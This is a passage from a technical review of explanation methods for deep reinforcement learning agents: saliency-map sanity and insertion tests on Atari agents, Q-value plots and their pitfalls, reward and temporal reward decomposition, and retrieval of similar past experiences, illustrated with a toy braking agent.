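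Most of the methods passed, except the blur method. Its maps changed relatively little when the researchers randomised the output layer, although that layer turns the network's internal activity into Q-values. Painting the circles black instead of blurring them made little difference. Measuring the change in only the chosen action's Q-value, instead of summing the changes in all of them, fixed most of the problem. A patch that strongly disturbs the hidden layers will probably disturb many of the Q-values whatever the output weights are. Puri and colleagues had already criticised the summed score when they proposed SARFA, and Huber and colleagues provided the first computational evidence against it.

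LIME did badly on one of the three similarity measures, but probably for a harmless reason. That measure compares edges, and all LIME maps of a frame share the outlines of the same segments.

Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the weights. The map can still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Inserting pixels in order of saliency

The second test checks whether the map ranks the pixels correctly. It starts with every pixel in the frame hidden and uncovers 84 at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the frame, beginning with the most salient. After each step the agent processes the partial frame. If the ranking is right, the agent's output for the chosen action should rise early, so the map's score is the area under the curve of that output against the number of pixels uncovered.

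Huber and colleagues ran the test with two outputs, and hid the pixels with either black or random noise. One output was the Q-value of the action, divided by its value for the complete frame. The other was the advantage, which is the action's Q-value minus the average over all actions. For the braking agent at d = 8 and v = 5, the average is 5.5, so braking has an advantage of 1.5. The Q-value depends on how good both the situation and the action are, while the advantage measures only how the action compares with the average.

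The table gives the best method and its score in each case, with the score of a randomly generated map in brackets.

| Game | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
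| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Blur 0.38 (0.40) |
| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | LIME 0.87 (0.89) |

With black, Occlusion Sensitivity was generally strong on Q-values and SARFA on advantages, except in Breakout. With noise, the methods' lead over random maps was much smaller, and in two games a random map had the best advantage score. The scores also varied widely from state to state; the 3.08 for Ms. Pac-Man has a standard deviation of 3.2.

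The ranking depended largely on the colour of the patches. The main comparison used Occlusion Sensitivity with black squares. When Huber and colleagues switched to grey squares, its Q-value score for Ms. Pac-Man rose from 0.54 to 2.98 in the noise test and fell from 3.08 to 0.32 in the black test. SARFA's scores changed in much the same way when they replaced black circles with blurred ones. They had already searched 4,918 combinations of settings for ones that would do well on all the tests.

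The researchers conclude that no method shows the most relevant region in general. Black is close to the background colour of most Atari games, so black patches roughly delete objects. With these patches, SARFA is therefore suited to finding which objects mattered for the choice of action, and Occlusion Sensitivity to finding which mattered for the agent's estimate of the state's value. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the other methods frequently highlighted the displayed score, but none of the SARFA maps they examined did. A player doesn't need the score to choose a move, though it is a good guide to the state's value.

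### Deletion tests and unfamiliar images

A deletion test works in the opposite direction. It removes the most salient pixels first, and if the map is good, the output should fall quickly. Zuo and colleagues used both tests on VisionMask, but Huber and colleagues left deletion out because it is so similar to how perturbation methods make their maps. Those methods score pixels by covering them, which gives them an advantage in a test that also covers pixels. *Explaining Neural Networks Using Attentive Knowledge Distillation* also advises against relying on deletion alone, since an accurate map and a completely wrong one can get the same score.

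In deletion tests, a fall in the output is taken to mean that the agent has lost information it was using, but the output may also fall because a half-erased frame is unlike anything the agent saw in training. Insertion has the same weakness, and there are signs of it in the results of Huber and colleagues, whose agents sometimes gave a completely hidden frame a higher value than the real one.

The braking agent shows how badly this can mislead. If we hide both of its inputs by setting them to 0, the Q-value of braking is 12, compared with 7 in the real state. Uncovering distance first gives the values 12, 12, 7, while uncovering speed first gives 12, 7, 7. Distance first has the larger area, so the test gives a higher score to a map that ranks distance highest, even though the formula for braking does not include distance. If we hide the inputs with d = 20 and v = 10 instead, the sequences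 are 2, 2, 7 and 2, 7, 7, and the correct map, which ranks speed highest, scores higher.

One response, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", is to train a new model on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks* explains that a retrained network can often do well with very few inputs, so its performance shows what information the inputs could provide, not what the original model used. Reinforcement learning adds a further problem, because a retrained agent would also gather different experiences.

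Because the game draws a proper frame, changing the game state reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it. No Amidar agent had encountered a score that started at 3,000 and counted down, so some of the lost reward in that experiment may have come from the unfamiliar scores.

All these tests lack an independent record of what the agent used. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) observe in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in the experiment where they had planted the hint pixels themselves. Maier and colleagues have rebuilt the Atari console as a program through which gradients can pass, and it reproduces 64 games exactly. Researchers could check explanation methods on this complex system because they know its workings completely. However, it does not show how an agent that plays the games works, and Maier and colleagues have not yet used it to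 test agents' saliency maps.

### From single maps to averages over training

Atrey and colleagues still regard saliency maps as a tool for exploration, a source of hypotheses that need testing by other means. In Pong, for example, Greydanus and colleagues suspected from their maps that their agent had overfitted to its particular opponent. The later experiments with hidden and motionless paddles established a dependence on the opponent in other Pong agents by changing the game.

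Beylier and colleagues try to make the exploration more systematic by tracking each object's share of the relevance through training. To guard against explanations the maps don't support, they compare agents under controlled conditions, test the findings against the agents' behaviour and repeat the main results with other kinds of saliency map. They also use the same frames throughout, so any change in an object's share must come from a change in the network.

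Researchers trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. All the agents first shifted relevance from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before their scores improved noticeably. The algorithms diverged later, when DQN and a variant called QR-DQN shifted relevance back towards the bricks. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the actor-critic agents were hardly affected. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks made no measurable difference to any of the agents.

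The replay buffer seems to be part of the cause. When the researchers varied its size from 100 to a million transitions, larger buffers raised the bricks' share from about 25 to about 60 per cent. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with the new colour. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

Two further studies varied the task. One used a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. Agents still gave that ball some relevance, and in trials where they could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the worthless one. The other study used a simulated arm that had to press coloured buttons. Agents gave the buttons more relevance if the buttons had moved around during training, which the researchers take as a sign that agents trained with fixed buttons had come to rely on their sense of the arm's position. This comparison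 is weaker because the two groups differed greatly in how well they had learned the task. Agents with moving buttons averaged −4.5 points, against 76.4 for the others. Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not conclusive.

Averaging answers part of the earlier criticism, because nobody can choose a striking frame to suit a story, and a prediction about a percentage can turn out wrong. But the percentages have the same faults as the maps. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in Pong, its share rose before the agent had learned anything, so concluding that an agent gives more weight to one object than another is risky. Comparing the same object across agents is safer, and the emphasis on bricks in DQN and QR-DQN appeared with all four saliency methods the researchers tried.

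The Amidar result is harder to dismiss because averaging over many frames would not have revealed the failure. The saliency of the score stayed almost the same while the agent's play got much worse. The best evidence in the Breakout study comes from recolouring the bricks, with the saliency averages suggesting which object to recolour. Even that shows only that the DQN agents depend on how the bricks look. They might use the bricks to aim the ball or to estimate how many points are left, and finding out which would take another change to the game.

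## Plotting Q-values and what the plots leave out

A DQN calculates an expected reward for each action at every step, so a developer can plot these Q-values without any attribution method. But every action in every state has its own Q-value, so each kind of plot shows only some of them, and the choice of plot affects what a viewer can conclude.

### Bars for a single state

The simplest plot has one bar per action. For the braking agent at d = 8 and v = 5, the bar for braking reaches 7 and the bar for coasting reaches 4. The agent chooses the action with the longer bar, which is braking, and the gap of 3 is the Q-value margin.

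The gap between Q-values is in units of reward, so a gap of 3 is wide if the penalty for a collision is 5 points and narrow if it is 1,000. Small gaps are also common because the agent returns to its policy after the action, so a wrong move often loses only the points needed to undo it. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Taxi, a standard test problem in which a taxi on a small grid loses 1 point per step and gains 20 for delivering its passenger. When the passenger was to the south, driving south had only a slightly higher Q-value than driving north or east. A taxi that goes the wrong way loses only about 2 points, for the step there and the step back, so the bars are nearly equal even though the policy has a clear choice of direction.

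People who don't know the reward function can't make this correction. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), study participants saw a display with the average Q-value along the agent's path, 9.85, and along an alternative, 9.69, and were told that higher was better. They could see which path the agent preferred, but not whether the difference of 0.16 came from a short detour or a small risk of disaster.

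### Maps over two state variables

A map shows where the decision would change. For the braking agent, put distance on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical axis, and colour each point by the margin of braking over coasting, 2 + v − 0.5d. The margin is zero along the line

v = 0.5d − 2

This line starts on the horizontal axis at d = 4 and rises by one unit of speed for every two units of distance. The agent brakes above the line and coasts below it. At d = 8, for example, the action changes at v = 2.

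The present state, at d = 8 and v = 5, lies well inside the braking region. The agent would be indifferent between braking and coasting if the vehicle were slower by 3 or further from the obstacle by 6. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would also multiply the margin between the two Q-values by ten, but it would not move the line where they are equal. A saliency map of the same decision gives one score for distance and one for speed. It does not show that the Q-value for braking is higher by 3, or that coasting would have the higher Q-value at this distance if the speed were below 2.

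Many published maps show the highest Q-value in each state instead of the margin. Such a map shows how well the agent is predicted to do, but it can hide which action the agent takes. For example, the braking agent brakes at d = 8 and v = 5 and coasts at d = 18 and v = 6, but its highest Q-value is 7 in both states, so the two points would have the same colour.

A two-variable map can cover the whole state space if the state has only two variables. *Policy Representation via Diffusion Probability Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses such a task, in which the state is a position on a plane. The paper's maps show the critic's Q-value for the policy's action at each of 10,000 positions. For PPO, which has no Q-values, the map shows the value of each state, so it doesn't show how the actions compare.

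### Contours over a range of actions

Some agents choose from a continuous range of actions, such as any brake pressure between 0 and 1. For a single state, the plot is then a curve of Q-value against pressure instead of a set of bars. If the agent also steers, the plot becomes a contour map with pressure on one axis and steering angle on the other, and the highest point marks the action with the best expected return.

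Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, plot Q-values in a form that is easier to read. Their robot arm chooses a point in a camera image to grasp at, and its network outputs a Q-value for every pixel, so the resulting "Q-Map" fits exactly over the image. It looks like a saliency map, but its bright pixels mark where the network predicts a high return from grasping, rather than where changing the image would change the output.

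### Glyphs for a whole state space

Racetrack is a simple driving problem in which a car on a grid must reach a goal without hitting a wall. Its state is a position and a velocity, each with two components, so a flat map cannot show all of it. At each step, the car either keeps its velocity or accelerates by one unit in one of eight directions. The road is slippery, so the acceleration sometimes has no effect.

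Groß, Klauck and colleagues, in *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*, put a small symbol, or glyph, in each grid cell. The user selects one or more velocities, and the tool offers three levels of detail:

- The Chosen Action glyph is a coloured drop that points in the direction of acceleration.
- The Directional Aggregation glyph is a similar drop, but it points in the average direction of all the actions, weighted by their Q-values.
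- The Q-Glyph shows all nine Q-values. Eight spikes on a circle stand for the accelerations and point outwards for positive values and inwards for negative ones, and a ring in the centre stands for keeping the same velocity.

The average direction can mislead. If swerving left and swerving right are equally good ways around an obstacle, they cancel out in the average, and the glyph looks the same as if the agent preferred not to accelerate.

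The tool can stack the glyphs of several policies. Groß and colleagues used this to compare a fully trained agent with the same agent 70 per cent of the way through training. When stationary at several positions, the earlier version steered towards the goal and the final one stayed where it was. The Q-Glyphs showed that the values had hardly changed. When the actions' Q-values are close, a little more training can reverse the agent's choice, and a display of only the chosen actions would not explain why.

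The scale of the glyphs can also hide how far a prediction falls outside the possible range. The rewards lie between −100 and 100, and Groß and colleagues note that true Q-values must lie in the same range, but their networks predicted values below −1,500. By default, the tool cuts these off at −100, so −150 looks the same as −1,500. The user can switch to the full range, but this squeezes all the possible values into a small part of the scale. A prediction outside the possible range is certainly wrong, so it is a useful warning.

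Twenty people who already knew about neural network policies tried the tool. They were correct 84 per cent of the time when judging policies and looking for weak regions. The study did not compare the tool with another display. The Chosen Action glyph, which shows no Q-values, was preferred by 55 per cent of participants, and the Q-Glyph by 30 per cent.

### PolicyExplainer

Mishra and colleagues built PolicyExplainer, an interactive program for people with no background in reinforcement learning. One panel shows each state as a row of rectangles, one per action, coloured by Q-value. Another lists the states in order of criticality, which is the advantage of the best action (its Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions). Criticality is 0 on the braking agent's zero-margin line, because the choice of action there doesn't change the expected return. The list helps users find the states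 where a wrong action would lower the expected return most.

The user can click on an action to ask why the agent chose it, drag from it to another action to ask why the agent did not choose that one, or ask when the agent takes an action in general. The program trains a decision tree to imitate the policy and answers with the relevant rules from the tree, not with the Q-values. For a "why not" question, it finds the nearest state in which the agent would take the other action and shows the two rules side by side. If someone asked why the braking agent did not coast, the nearest coasting state would be just across the line from d = 9.2 and v = 2.6. As with gradients, the answer depends on the units, because "nearest" is measured by straight-line distance between lists of feature values.

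The trees matched the policies in at least 99 per cent of states, which was possible because the program learned from a complete list of states. In the HIV treatment example, where the real states are continuous, this list held only the 568 most important ones.

In an example called StackBot, a robot that can carry two boxes delivers them one at a time because its training made it cautious. The Q-values show that expected reward drops slightly if it picks up the second box, and the rules show that it picks up a box only when its hands are empty. Both displays describe the habit correctly, but a user could not learn the reason for it from either one.

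Mishra and colleagues compared PolicyExplainer with an interface that gave the same kinds of answers in text. Ten computer science students used both on the Taxi problem and said when they thought they understood. On average, "why" questions took them 40 seconds with PolicyExplainer and 98 with text, "why not" questions took 59 and 87, and "when" questions took 56 with both. The text averages leave out several attempts that participants abandoned because the sentences were too long. Everyone rated PolicyExplainer 6 or 7 out of 7 for being easy to understand, and the text 5 or lower.

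The ratings are clear, but they cover the whole program, so they can't show whether the Q-value panel helped, though four of the students called the Q-values intuitive. The published version of the paper reports that participants interpreted every explanation correctly in the trials they finished, with either interface, so the text was unpleasant to use but not misleading. Mishra and colleagues also showed PolicyExplainer to three HIV researchers, who found it easy to use. One of them wanted confidence values instead of Q-values, which is sensible for someone who has to decide whether to trust a recommendation.

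### Slices and empty regions

Most agents have far more than two state variables, so a flat map has to hold the others fixed. *Vanishing Bias Heuristic-guided Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2023) plots the Q-values of an agent that lands a spacecraft, varying the horizontal and vertical positions and setting the other six variables to zero. The highest Q-value is near the landing pad, and the paper presents this as a sign that the agent has learned correct Q-values. With those six variables at zero, the craft is upright and motionless at every point on the map, so the plot can't show the Q-values for a craft that reaches the pad too fast or at an angle. Those cases matter most in a landing.

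A slice can mislead when it fixes a variable at its average. Suppose the braking agent also observed how wet the road was, from w = 0 for dry to w = 1 for wet, and wetness lowered the Q-value of coasting by 4w. The map for a dry road would be the one described above, with the switch at v = 2 when d = 8. On a wet road, the agent would brake at any speed at that distance. If every road is either fully wet or fully dry, fixing w at its average of 0.5 would put the switch at v = 0, which is wrong for both kinds of road.

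Researchers still often fix the unplotted values at their averages. *A quantum-classical reinforcement learning model to play Atari games* (2024) plots the Q-values of a Breakout agent over two of the 3,136 numbers that its convolutional layers produce. The researchers picked the two at random and fixed the rest at their averages over one episode. The plotted combinations may not correspond to any frame of the game, and neither axis has a meaning that a person could name.

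Maps also have colours where the agent had no data, because a network outputs a number for any input. At d = 25 and v = 9, the braking agent's formulas favour coasting by 1.5. The highest speed in its log is 5.5, so this part of the map is extrapolation, but it looks as definite as the rest. The Breakout plot varies each feature only within the range that occurred in the episode, which excludes extreme values but still allows strange combinations of ordinary ones.

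If the state has two variables, drawing the logged states on the map solves most of this problem. For larger states, *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Deshpande, 2020) describes Vizarel, a program that compresses the replay buffer into a two-dimensional cloud of points. The cloud shows which kinds of state the agent has met often. Larger points mark transitions where the agent's estimate differed more from the combined reward and next value, so users can look for groups of states in which the Q-values are still unreliable.

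### Values that are too high

Q-learning tends to overestimate Q-values because its update uses the highest estimate in the next state. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each estimate is too high by 1 or too low by 1 with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates is 6 in three cases out of four and 4 in the remaining case, so it averages 5.5, even though each estimate averages 5. With ten such actions, the highest estimate would average almost 6. The update then passes this error to the estimate for the preceding state.

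All the Q-values on a plot may be too high. A uniform error would not change the differences between actions, but errors are rarely uniform, so the agent will favour whichever action it overrates.

Lu and colleagues use a common remedy for this bias during training. The current network picks the best next action, and an older copy of the network estimates that action's value, so a single overestimate is less likely to affect both steps. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the copy shares many of the current network's errors. To check a plotted value directly, a developer can run many rollouts from the corresponding state and compare their average discounted return with the prediction.

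### A critic that disagrees with the actor

In an actor-critic agent, the plot shows the critic's estimates, but a separate network chooses the action. If an actor trained on the braking agent's Q-values had learned to brake only above v = 0.5d − 1, the vehicle would coast at d = 8 and v = 2.5, even though the critic's Q-value would be 0.5 higher for braking than for coasting. A map of the critic's margin would show the wrong action everywhere between the actor's line and the line where the margin is zero.

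*Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) shows how this disagreement arises in real agents. Their actors learn by moving the action uphill on the critic's curve, and can stop at a low peak even if a higher one exists elsewhere. For a simulated pendulum, the curve was smooth and easy to climb, but in a harder, restricted version of the task it had many peaks. The paper's method trains extra actors on versions of the curve with the lower peaks flattened. Plotted on the original curve, these actors' choices often had higher Q-values than the single actor's choice.

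A plot of an actor-critic agent should therefore mark the action the agent took. If the mark is not at the top of the curve, the explanation is not that the action had the highest Q-value.

### One number for many futures

Even a perfectly accurate Q-value doesn't show how large each expected reward is or when it arrives. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can go up or down. If it goes up, it reaches a treasure chest worth 4 points after a few steps. If it goes down, it collects four coins worth 1 point each along the way. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. From these numbers alone, the two routes look similar and the choice looks close. The table shows the discounted rewards that add up to each Q-value.

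| Route | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes earn 4 points in total. The drone goes down only because it collects the coins sooner that way and discounting favours early rewards. A reader can't work that out from the Q-values 3.26 and 3.52.

A Q-value also averages over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The braking agent's 7 could be a certain 7, or a 90 per cent chance of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of −20. The bar is the same height in both cases, though an engineer would care about the difference. Some algorithms learn the whole distribution of returns. Towers and colleagues mention one called C51, whose inventors designed it mainly to improve performance.

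### Splitting the value by source

Reward decomposition divides the Q-value according to where the reward comes from. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from a reward that is a sum of meaningful types, such as safety and speed. The agent learns one Q-value for each type c, and these add up to the ordinary one:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

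During training, all the types have to use the same next action, the one with the highest total. Lu and colleagues do this in their robot's update rule:

change in Q_c ∝ r_c + γQ_c(s′, a*) − Q_c(s, a)

Here a* is the next action with the highest total Q-value. If each reward type instead used the action that maximises its own Q-value, the safety values would be based on a cautious future and the speed values on a reckless one, so their sum would not describe any single policy.

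To explain a choice between two actions, the reward difference explanation subtracts the Q-values type by type. Here is an invented breakdown for the braking agent at d = 8 and v = 5:

| Reward type | Brake | Coast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | −1 | −7 | +6 |
| Recovered energy | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Progress | 9 | 11 | −2 |
| Comfort | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | +3 |

Braking is slower and less comfortable, but the lower risk of collision outweighs both. Such a table becomes hard to read with a dozen reward types, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also propose a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps the smallest set of advantages that together exceed the total of the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 4 and the collision advantage is 6, so the explanation keeps "fewer collisions" and leaves out the recovered energy.

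Lu and colleagues apply this to a robot arm that must pick up objects of a certain shape in a set order of colours. The robot has one Q-Map for each property. Bar charts compare the object it chose with the one it would have chosen based on each property alone, and a template turns the result into a sentence, such as that the robot chose an object for its colour and not its shape. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extend decomposition to a broad class of actor-critic agents and use it to find out why an agent is failing to learn. Saulières notes that several groups combine decomposition with other explanations. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that decomposition helped people identify an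 agent's priorities.

The method needs a reward with meaningful parts, and someone has to define them before training. If the environment supplies only a score or a win at the end, the reward may have no natural parts. For the drone, splitting the reward into coins and treasure would show that the routes offer different rewards, but not when those rewards arrive.

### Splitting the value by time

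Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD), the method that Towers and colleagues propose, supplies the missing timing. It relies on the fact that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, even when the quantities depend on one another. A Q-value is therefore equal to the expected rewards of the next N steps plus a remainder:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀] + E[γr₁] + … + E[γᴺ⁻¹rₙ₋₁] + E[everything from step N onwards]

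Here rₙ₋₁ is the reward at the last of the N steps. Many different sequences have the same sum, so an ordinary Q-value isn't enough to recover the sequence, and the network has to learn the sequence itself.

A TRD network has N + 1 outputs per action instead of a DQN's one, and the agent adds up each action's outputs to choose what to do. Towers and colleagues first tried to train the sum in the usual way, but the individual outputs did not settle on the right values, presumably because only their total affected the error. They therefore changed the training rule to compare each output with its own target.

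The drone's lower route shows how the targets work. After one step down, the sequence for the next state is 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, with a remainder of 0. Multiplying by 0.95 and moving everything one place later gives 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81. The reward just received, 0, goes in the empty first place, which gives the sequence in the table. In general, the last two entries are combined after the move, so the remainder includes everything too far away to list.

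Each output can cover several steps, so that the same number of outputs extends further into the future. Thirty outputs of one step and six outputs of five steps both cover 30 steps, but the six outputs show only roughly when a reward will come.

Towers and colleagues added TRD to existing DQN agents for three Atari games. The new agent first learned from the old agent's replay buffer, with an extra term in its training that pulled its policy towards the old one, and then practised in the game. Across the settings they tried, the new agents came close to the old agents' scores, and longer sequences didn't reduce performance. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, puts the retraining needed at two million steps. Training ran about 10 per cent slower. These are the final scores from one training run per game with N = 25:

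| Game | Original DQN | With TRD |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The scores show that TRD need not make an agent worse, but the new agent may still make different decisions from the old one. Its Q-values came close to the old agent's, especially when each output covered a single step. Even so, when two actions have nearly equal Q-values, a small difference can change which one the agent chooses. The explanations are about the new agent, so a developer who wants to use them should also deploy that agent.

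With N = 40, the plots of expected rewards are easy to follow. In one Space Invaders frame, the agent predicted a reward every 8 or 9 steps, and in one Breakout frame, every 15 steps. Because the training rewards in these games were 0 or 1, each bar's height is also the predicted probability of a reward at that step. In Space Invaders, the next two rewards appeared as sharp peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead, while the fourth was spread over steps 30 to 40 because the agent could not predict exactly when it would come.

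Comparing two actions can also show why their Q-values differ. In a frame from Seaquest, firing brought the same reward as doing nothing, but slightly earlier, and after that the two sequences did not differ. An ordinary Q-value plot would have shown a small gap but not the reason for it.

TRD can also make saliency maps more specific, because Grad-CAM can explain a single output. In Breakout, the map for a reward one step away highlighted the ball, while the map for a reward 40 steps away highlighted the bricks more than the ball. This is consistent with the bricks mattering to the agent's estimate of the remaining rewards, but doesn't confirm it.

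Each bar is still an average, so different outcomes can look the same. Bars of 0.5 at steps 5 and 6 could mean that one reward is certain to arrive at one step or the other, or that there is a 50 per cent chance of a reward at both. Rewards of +1 and −1 can also cancel out and leave no bar. Towers and colleagues suggest learning a probability distribution for each step, and combining TRD with a split by source. The bars also show only rewards, not what the agent will be doing when it earns them. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, address this by predicting the expected outcomes at each future step after an action.

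Dividing the estimate into parts, however it is done, doesn't show which experiences produced it. In the invented breakdown, coasting has a value of −7 for collisions. Experience A in the log, a collision after coasting at almost the same distance and speed, may be the source, but the agent could also have reached −7 from different collisions or from values that spread back from later states. All the updates changed the same few numbers in the agent's formulas, and it's impossible to tell from those numbers which experience changed them, so the source has to be found using the training log.

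## Retrieving similar past experiences

A Q-value predicts how much reward the agent will collect, but it doesn't show the events that lead to that reward. Another way to explain a decision is to search a recording of the agent's earlier behaviour for a similar moment and play what happened next. For the decision to brake at d = 8 and v = 5, the program might show a short clip of the vehicle braking to a stop from a similar distance and speed. How useful the clip is depends on which recording the program searches and how it measures similarity.

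### The Dataset Similarity Explanation

Towers sets out a simple version of this idea, called the Dataset Similarity Explanation. It needs an embedding E, which turns each observation into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how far apart two observations are. The procedure has six steps:

1. Store a long sequence of observations and actions, (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂) and so on, in the order in which they occurred.
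2. Compute the embedding of every stored observation and of the observation to explain, ô.
3. Find the stored observation oᵢ with the smallest Euclidean (straight-line) distance ‖E(oᵢ) − E(ô)‖.
4. Play the next n steps of the recording from that point as a video.
5. Exclude all observations within n steps of oᵢ, before or after it, from the rest of the search.
6. Go back to step 3 until there are K clips.

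Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so without the exclusion in step 5, the second clip would probably start one frame before or after the first instead of coming from a different occasion. Several clips are useful because the game and the agent can both behave randomly, so similar situations can lead to different outcomes.

Towers tested the method on Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, using trained agents of two types, DQN and the later Rainbow. The memory held 60,000 observation-action pairs. Each explanation consisted of two 50-step clips, each lasting five seconds at ten frames per second. Towers chose these settings by judgement, as a compromise between one ten-second clip and ten one-second clips.

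The search compares only observations, not the stored actions, so a clip can start with a different action from the one it is supposed to explain. The published pseudocode also doesn't check where episodes end, so a clip that starts near the end of one game could continue into the next.

A 50-step clip may also end before anything important happens. To avoid this, Towers's Skill Explanation first identifies which skill the agent is using, where a skill is a recurring sequence of actions with a common goal. It then plays a recorded example of that skill, which can include the moments before the matching state. But the skills that a clustering program found in Breakout ranged from one action to several hundred, and Towers had to limit the length of the videos.

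Towers also measured how well the actions in two skill examples lined up, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hand-labelled skills scored between 0.49 and 0.56 when both examples came from the same skill, and between 0.33 and 0.41 when they came from different ones. The program's skills were much less distinct. Examples from two different skills scored 0.64, while three of the four skills scored lower than that when both examples came from the same skill.

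### What a clip adds to the other explanations

A clip shows an action and its consequences, unlike a saliency map or a Q-value plot, and the viewer doesn't need to know what a Q-value is. For the drone in the previous section, a clip of the lower route would show it picking up one coin after another, which viewers couldn't tell from the Q-value of 3.52. The method also works for agents that have no Q-values, such as PPO agents, because the embedding can come from any network layer or from the observations. In a later experiment by Towers and colleagues, people identified an agent's goal more accurately with these clips than with any of three other explanations.

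However, a clip shows only one possible outcome. If braking leads to a bad outcome 10 per cent of the time and each clip is an independent sample, two clips will both show a good outcome 81 per cent of the time. A user would need 29 clips to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad outcome.

The viewer also has to guess why the agent acted as it did. A clip of the vehicle braking near an obstacle doesn't show whether the agent was responding to the distance, the speed or both.

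### The braking agent's nearest cases

The braking agent's log has four experiences, so the whole search fits in a table. One embedding uses the state, (d, v), and the other uses the agent's two Q-values. At d = 8 and v = 5, the Q-values are 4 for coasting and 7 for braking.

| Experience | Distance in (d, v) | Q(coast), Q(brake) | Distance in Q-values | Logged action | Present agent's action | Logged outcome |
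|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 4.25, 7 | 0.25 | coast | brake | collision |
| B | 1.12 | 2.5, 6.5 | 1.58 | brake | brake | safe stop |
| C | 12.00 | 10, 7 | 6.00 | coast | coast | safe |
| D | 4.00 | 12, 11 | 8.94 | coast | coast | safe |

For example, B differs from the present state by 1 in distance to the obstacle and 0.5 in speed, so its distance from the present state in (d, v) is √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. From nearest to farthest, the experiences rank A, B, D, C by distance in (d, v) and A, B, C, D by distance in Q-values. Experience D is as far from the obstacle as the present state, but its low speed makes both actions much more promising, so its Q-values are far from those of the present state.

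The first ranking also depends on the units. If the designers had recorded speed in a unit a quarter as large, every recorded speed would be four times as high. D would then be 16 away from the present state and C would still be 12 away, so C would rank as more similar than D.

When retrieving two clips, both embeddings return A and B. The agent is about to brake, but the first clip shows the vehicle coasting into a collision.

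### Choosing an embedding

Comparing states by their raw pixels is a poor choice for agents that play from images. Two Breakout frames with the same bricks would look almost identical even if the ball were on opposite sides of the screen, because the ball covers so few pixels. Towers therefore used the activations of a hidden layer, the numbers the agent's network computes between the image and its Q-values. States that the network treats alike should have similar activations.

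In the first version, principal component analysis reduced the activations to the directions in which they varied most, and t-SNE then arranged the results as points on a plane. This is convenient for drawing a map but less suitable for a search. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together and can distort larger distances, so the distance between two points is not a reliable measure of how different they are. Standard t-SNE also has no way to add a new point to a finished map, and the observation to explain is normally new.

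For the later experiment, Towers switched to an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. It compressed the hidden activations to 16 numbers and can process a new observation directly. Towers acknowledges that better embeddings may exist but focuses on the explanations. A weakness is that the autoencoder learns to preserve whatever helps reconstruct the activations, even if this doesn't affect the agent's choice of action.

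A search can also work without an embedding. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, a program that finds clips matching a user's description. In a driving task, experts define properties such as "in the top lane" or "behind another car", and the program labels every recorded state with them. The user can then ask for a clip that starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4. This lets the user decide what counts as similar, but someone has to define the properties, and the user may not think to ask about the one that matters.

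### Training logs and rollouts

Experience A comes from the training log, which includes exploration and early mistakes, so it is a poor guide to how the finished agent behaves. In the same state, the finished agent would brake, with a margin of 2.75. The caption "what the agent does in similar situations" would therefore be false for this clip.

Cases from rollouts avoid most of this problem because the finished policy chose the actions. Towers's method assumes that an agent will act as it did in similar situations before, which Towers notes should be true of fixed agents. It isn't true of an agent that was still learning during the recording. Even in a rollout, some agents occasionally act at random, so the recording should mark those steps.

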